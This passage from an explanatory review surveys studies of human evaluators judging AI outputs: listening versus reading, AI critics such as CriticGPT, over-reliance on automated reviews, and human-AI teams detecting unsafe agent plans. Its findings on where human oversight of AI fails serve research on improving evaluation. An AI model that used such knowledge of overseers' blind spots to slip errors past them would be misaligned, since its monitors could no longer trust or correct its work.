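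The listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment may also have been too generous. They rated the answers about 7 points higher than the people who had originally held the conversations did, while readers' ratings were almost the same as the original ones. The experiment had no list of errors, so it can't show whose ratings were more accurate.

These results favour reading for evaluators who check facts, preferably once the whole answer is on the screen. A small test in Chain-of-Talkers also supports reading, since annotators answered more questions correctly after reading descriptions than after hearing them. An evaluator of a voice assistant could listen first to judge how well the answer works as speech, then read a transcript to look for errors.

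### Hearing mistakes in transcripts

People often miss mistakes when listening, even when they know what the words should be. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 people record short sentences. Software transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. In one example, "I do recommend your book" became "I really do command your book group".

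Participants correctly judged whether the transcript contained a mistake 76% to 85% of the time, depending on how the voice read it. But when asked to locate the mistakes, they found only 49% of them. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of wrong words, but just 2% of added words. Even so, between 86% and 94% of participants said it was easy to identify errors, so evaluators' confidence may be a poor guide to how much they have missed.

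Slowing down the whole recording didn't help. Participants did best when the voice slowed down only for transcripts the software was unsure about, but the only significant improvement was over slowing the whole recording.

Playing a recording again may not help much either. In *Identifying speech input errors through audio only interaction*, an earlier set of studies by Hong and Findlater, listeners also missed more than half of the mistakes. Adding pauses between words helped them, but repeating the recording did not. Experience with synthetic speech doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues), blind people, who had used such voices extensively, identified 42% of the mistakes, and sighted people identified 38%. Nowrin and Vertanen report that this difference was not significant.

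None of these results compares listeners with people who read the transcripts, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from listening. They also concern spotting misheard words, which is a different task from spotting a false claim in a fluent answer. They apply most directly to evaluators who dictate their critiques. If the software adds a "not" to "this date is right", an evaluator who checks the transcript only by listening to it could easily miss the change and submit a false alarm.

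## Critiques written with the help of an AI critic

An evaluator can also start from criticisms written by an AI critic. The evaluator then has to decide which criticisms are right and still look for errors the critic missed. A good critic should help the evaluator find more errors, but the evaluator may also accept false alarms or stop searching after seeing the critic's list.

### Hidden flaws in summaries

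OpenAI tested AI-assisted critiques on short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to critique the summaries. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers collected three summaries for each question: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Some people critiqued each summary with help, and others critiqued it without. Everyone had to list as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could click to copy into their own list and then edit.

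People who had help from an AI critic listed about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The writers of the misleading summaries checked whether these flaws were real by going through the critiques of their own work.

| Critiques of misleading summaries | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 45% | 27% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 71% | 73% |
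| False alarms per summary (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The difference in hidden flaws found is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01, estimated from the published standard errors). Precision barely changed, but people made more criticisms with help, so they also raised about 70% more false alarms. Even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and many were about things a summary had left out. People also found more serious flaws. On the model's own summaries, where nobody had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found something to criticise in 78% of cases with the AI critic's help and 54% without it.

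People who had the model's help seem to have come up with fewer criticisms themselves. They copied about as many from the model as people without help found in total, but their own total was only about 50% higher, so they must have added roughly half as many of their own as people without help did. This doesn't prove they searched less, because the model had probably already listed some flaws they would have found. They edited only 15% of the criticisms they copied.

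### Bugs in code

OpenAI later repeated the idea with a stronger model and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes part of the code and attaches a comment to it.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors checked that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. A second set of code had natural bugs that someone had already noticed when rating ChatGPT's answers. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find.

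Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes. Those who had CriticGPT's help started with its comments already filled in. They often deleted these comments or kept them unchanged, and less often edited them or added their own.

Contractors also compared the finished critiques, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, missed any serious problem, or contained an invented bug or a nitpick.

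On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT alone caught substantially more than people alone. The comparison on the natural bugs also included people working with CriticGPT.

| Natural bugs | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | lowest | higher | about the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks | fewest | most | in between |
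| Preferred to a critique by a person alone | – | 63% | 60% |

CriticGPT helped people find more problems, and they removed some of its false alarms. The critiques people wrote with CriticGPT were no more complete than the ones it wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because the bugs were difficult or because people had gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. If they are right, speech or another medium that makes it easier to report more problems might also raise the detection rate for people working without a critic.

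CriticGPT also reported problems in some ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Contractors reviewed these answers with the critiques and, in 24% of cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the first check covered only answers in which CriticGPT had reported problems, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much its critiques helped people see the problems.

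The critics didn't help significantly with difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and an early version of the critic failed to spot the bugs in them.

### More errors or fewer false alarms

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch any particular bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of:

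predicted quality + *b* × number of quoted passages

A separate model, trained on the contractors' ratings, predicted the quality of each critique, and the bonus *b* rewarded longer critiques. CriticGPT quoted an average of two to five passages, depending on the size of *b*. Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. People working with CriticGPT balanced the two better than the model alone did at any setting of *b*.

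The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

For a later code reviewer that programmers use in their daily work, OpenAI chose to have fewer false alarms and accept that it would miss more bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

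value = *p* × saving − cost of checking − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is right. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when *p* is above 21%. If it saves only 10 minutes, *p* has to be above 75%. A critic should therefore report a suspected serious error even when the suspicion is probably wrong, but report a minor one only when fairly certain.

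Trębacz and colleagues prefer automatic checks during training to catch as many errors as possible, even if that means more false alarms. People who evaluate outputs for training have reason to want fewer false alarms, because checking every comment takes time, but also to catch more errors, because any they miss may end up in the training data.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the later reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of the reviewer's precision, because programmers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

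### Correct answers and explanations

An evaluator can get help from a correct answer as well as from a critic. For *Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Yu and colleagues gave paid experts one to compare with the answer they had to criticise. In one critique, an expert pointed out that a recipe for modelling clay listed "baking power" when it needed baking soda. The team kept 1,317 examples to train a critic model.

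Every expert was given a correct answer to make errors easier to spot, so the project can't show how much it helped. It could also lead people to criticise harmless differences between it and the answer they were critiquing. Some of the "correct" answers contained errors, and the team removed the examples in which experts flagged this.

The model's explanation of its answer could also affect the critique. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, had people criticise explanations that had led a model to wrong answers in reading tests. The explanations came in five formats, including plain quotations from the text, quotations with notes, and a tree of yes-or-no questions. For each explanation, people located the error, identified its type, described it and suggested a fix, in that order. GPT-3.5 then revised the explanation and answered again.

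On general reading questions, the new answer was right about 30% of the time when the explanation was plain quotations, and 37% to 39% of the time with the other formats. On medical questions, quotations with notes did best at 20%, and step-by-step plans did worst at 9%. People found plain quotations the easiest to criticise, but how easy they found a format didn't match how well their feedback worked.

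The format may have had more effect on how well the model could use an objection than on what people objected to. In one medical example, the feedback on all five explanations suggested considering a control group, in almost the same words for four of them.

These results are about fixing errors, not detecting them, because the researchers chose only wrong answers. The results also don't show whether asking for the four parts separately works better than a single text box, because everyone got the same four prompts.

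### Staying with the critic's list

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two errors people make when they rely too much on automated help, a distinction it takes from earlier research on automation. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag.

The clearest evidence of omission comes from an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024). In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, they analysed 72 reviews in which 29 developers checked small programs containing 48 seeded issues in total. The developers worked without help, with a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or with a review listing every seeded issue, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic.

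| Average per review | No help | ChatGPT's review | Review with every seeded issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues already listed | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues that developers added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about 50% more issues overall but no more of the seeded ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded issues on average, and developers added hardly any of the rest. If they had found the rest at their usual rate of about 50%, they would have reported about 71% of the seeded issues.

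Some of the remaining issues may have been hard for people as well as ChatGPT. But the developers tended to stay on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Reviews written without help covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for reviews that started from ChatGPT's. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

Two other developers rated the extra issues from ChatGPT as less severe than the seeded ones (1.6 against 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3). The help didn't save time either, because people had to read and check the comments.

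The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Under its statistical model, the odds of finding a seeded issue with ChatGPT's help could be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. For someone who would find 50% of the issues alone, the true rate with help could be between about 33% and 66%.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. It also describes a workplace study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and the changes took longer to close on average.

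People can stop searching for themselves when an AI makes suggestions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked events in sleep recordings with an AI model's help. One expert chose to check only the model's suggestions and skip the rest of the recording, which would make it impossible to find any events the model had missed.

Stronger critics reduce this risk but don't remove it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so combining several critics' lists can help, as it does with lists from separate software reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information, so evaluators using an AI critic might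 benefit from looking for what is missing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the combined list could contain many.

### When the AI is wrong

Recent studies separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. This matters because the AI's help can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others saw either three possible answers with reasons or a task that a model had divided into smaller questions and mostly answered. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

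| Accuracy | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the first model (Sonnet) got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items the second model (Gemini) got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans, in one set of tasks | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Sonnet suggested the three answers, and Gemini divided up the tasks. By these figures, people who saw the three answers made about 220 fewer correct judgements on the items Sonnet got wrong and about 190 more on those it got right. Because the gains offset most of the losses, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

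Both kinds of help lowered the detection rate for unsafe plans (last row of the table) and reduced false alarms on safe plans.

Giving people a list of answers to choose from did little to help when the model's top answer was wrong. Even when the right answer was on the list, they picked it only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another. They saw the answers in random order and didn't know which one the model ranked first, so they weren't simply following its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

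Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences. They also identified the models' mistakes from separate runs, so the advice people saw didn't always contain the same mistakes. For some factual questions, the models could search the web in those runs but not when helping people.

The kind of information a critic provides seems to matter a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of helping people check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least certain, people did better (71.3% against 60.5%).

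The researchers therefore let the fact-checker decide the other sentences and gave people these 280. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's search results and selected evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. If they were again given the same 280 difficult sentences, they must have judged about 85% of them correctly. Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led them to rely on the AI too much.

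As people improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A short trial could therefore make an AI critic look more useful than it would be to experienced evaluators.

Citing evidence also seems to have helped court staff and others who check long documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to help people check whether court filings met legal requirements. People made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three requirements. The assistant generally raised precision, with no evidence of lower recall, and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Citations are useful here because a reviewer can open the document and check a date or an amount much faster than by searching every page.

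In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with more negative views of AI missed fewer of its errors. They also changed more figures that were already right, but were still more accurate overall. More than half of the participants didn't answer the survey about attitudes, so this pattern may not hold for everyone.

One way to limit over-reliance is to have evaluators submit their own critique before they see the AI's. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing it. Evaluators should then still report the errors they would find on their own, but the process would take longer, and they could still accept the critic's false alarms afterwards.

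### Does the medium of the help matter?

None of these experiments gave people the same criticisms in different media, such as speech and text. Jain and colleagues varied the information, Malaviya and colleagues varied the format of the explanation, and *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) varied the timing. In the 2025 study, developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that offered an AI review at the start and another that answered when asked. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preferences don't show which tool helped them find more bugs.

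In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), software marked possible errors in translations before people reviewed them. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the annotations were of the same quality. The researchers found little sign that people relied too much on the marks. But they compared the marks only with no help, not with a written list of the same warnings. Time per error can also fall simply because people leave more errors marked.

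Small differences in the interface could affect which errors end up in a critique. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people had to click to include a criticism from the model, while people working with CriticGPT had to delete the comments they didn't want. A tired evaluator who does nothing would leave out a correct criticism in the first case and submit an incorrect one in the second.

In both experiments, accepting the model's comment took much less effort than typing a new one, which may partly explain why people added so few. Letting them speak their additions could make it easier to report errors that the critic missed, but neither experiment tested this.
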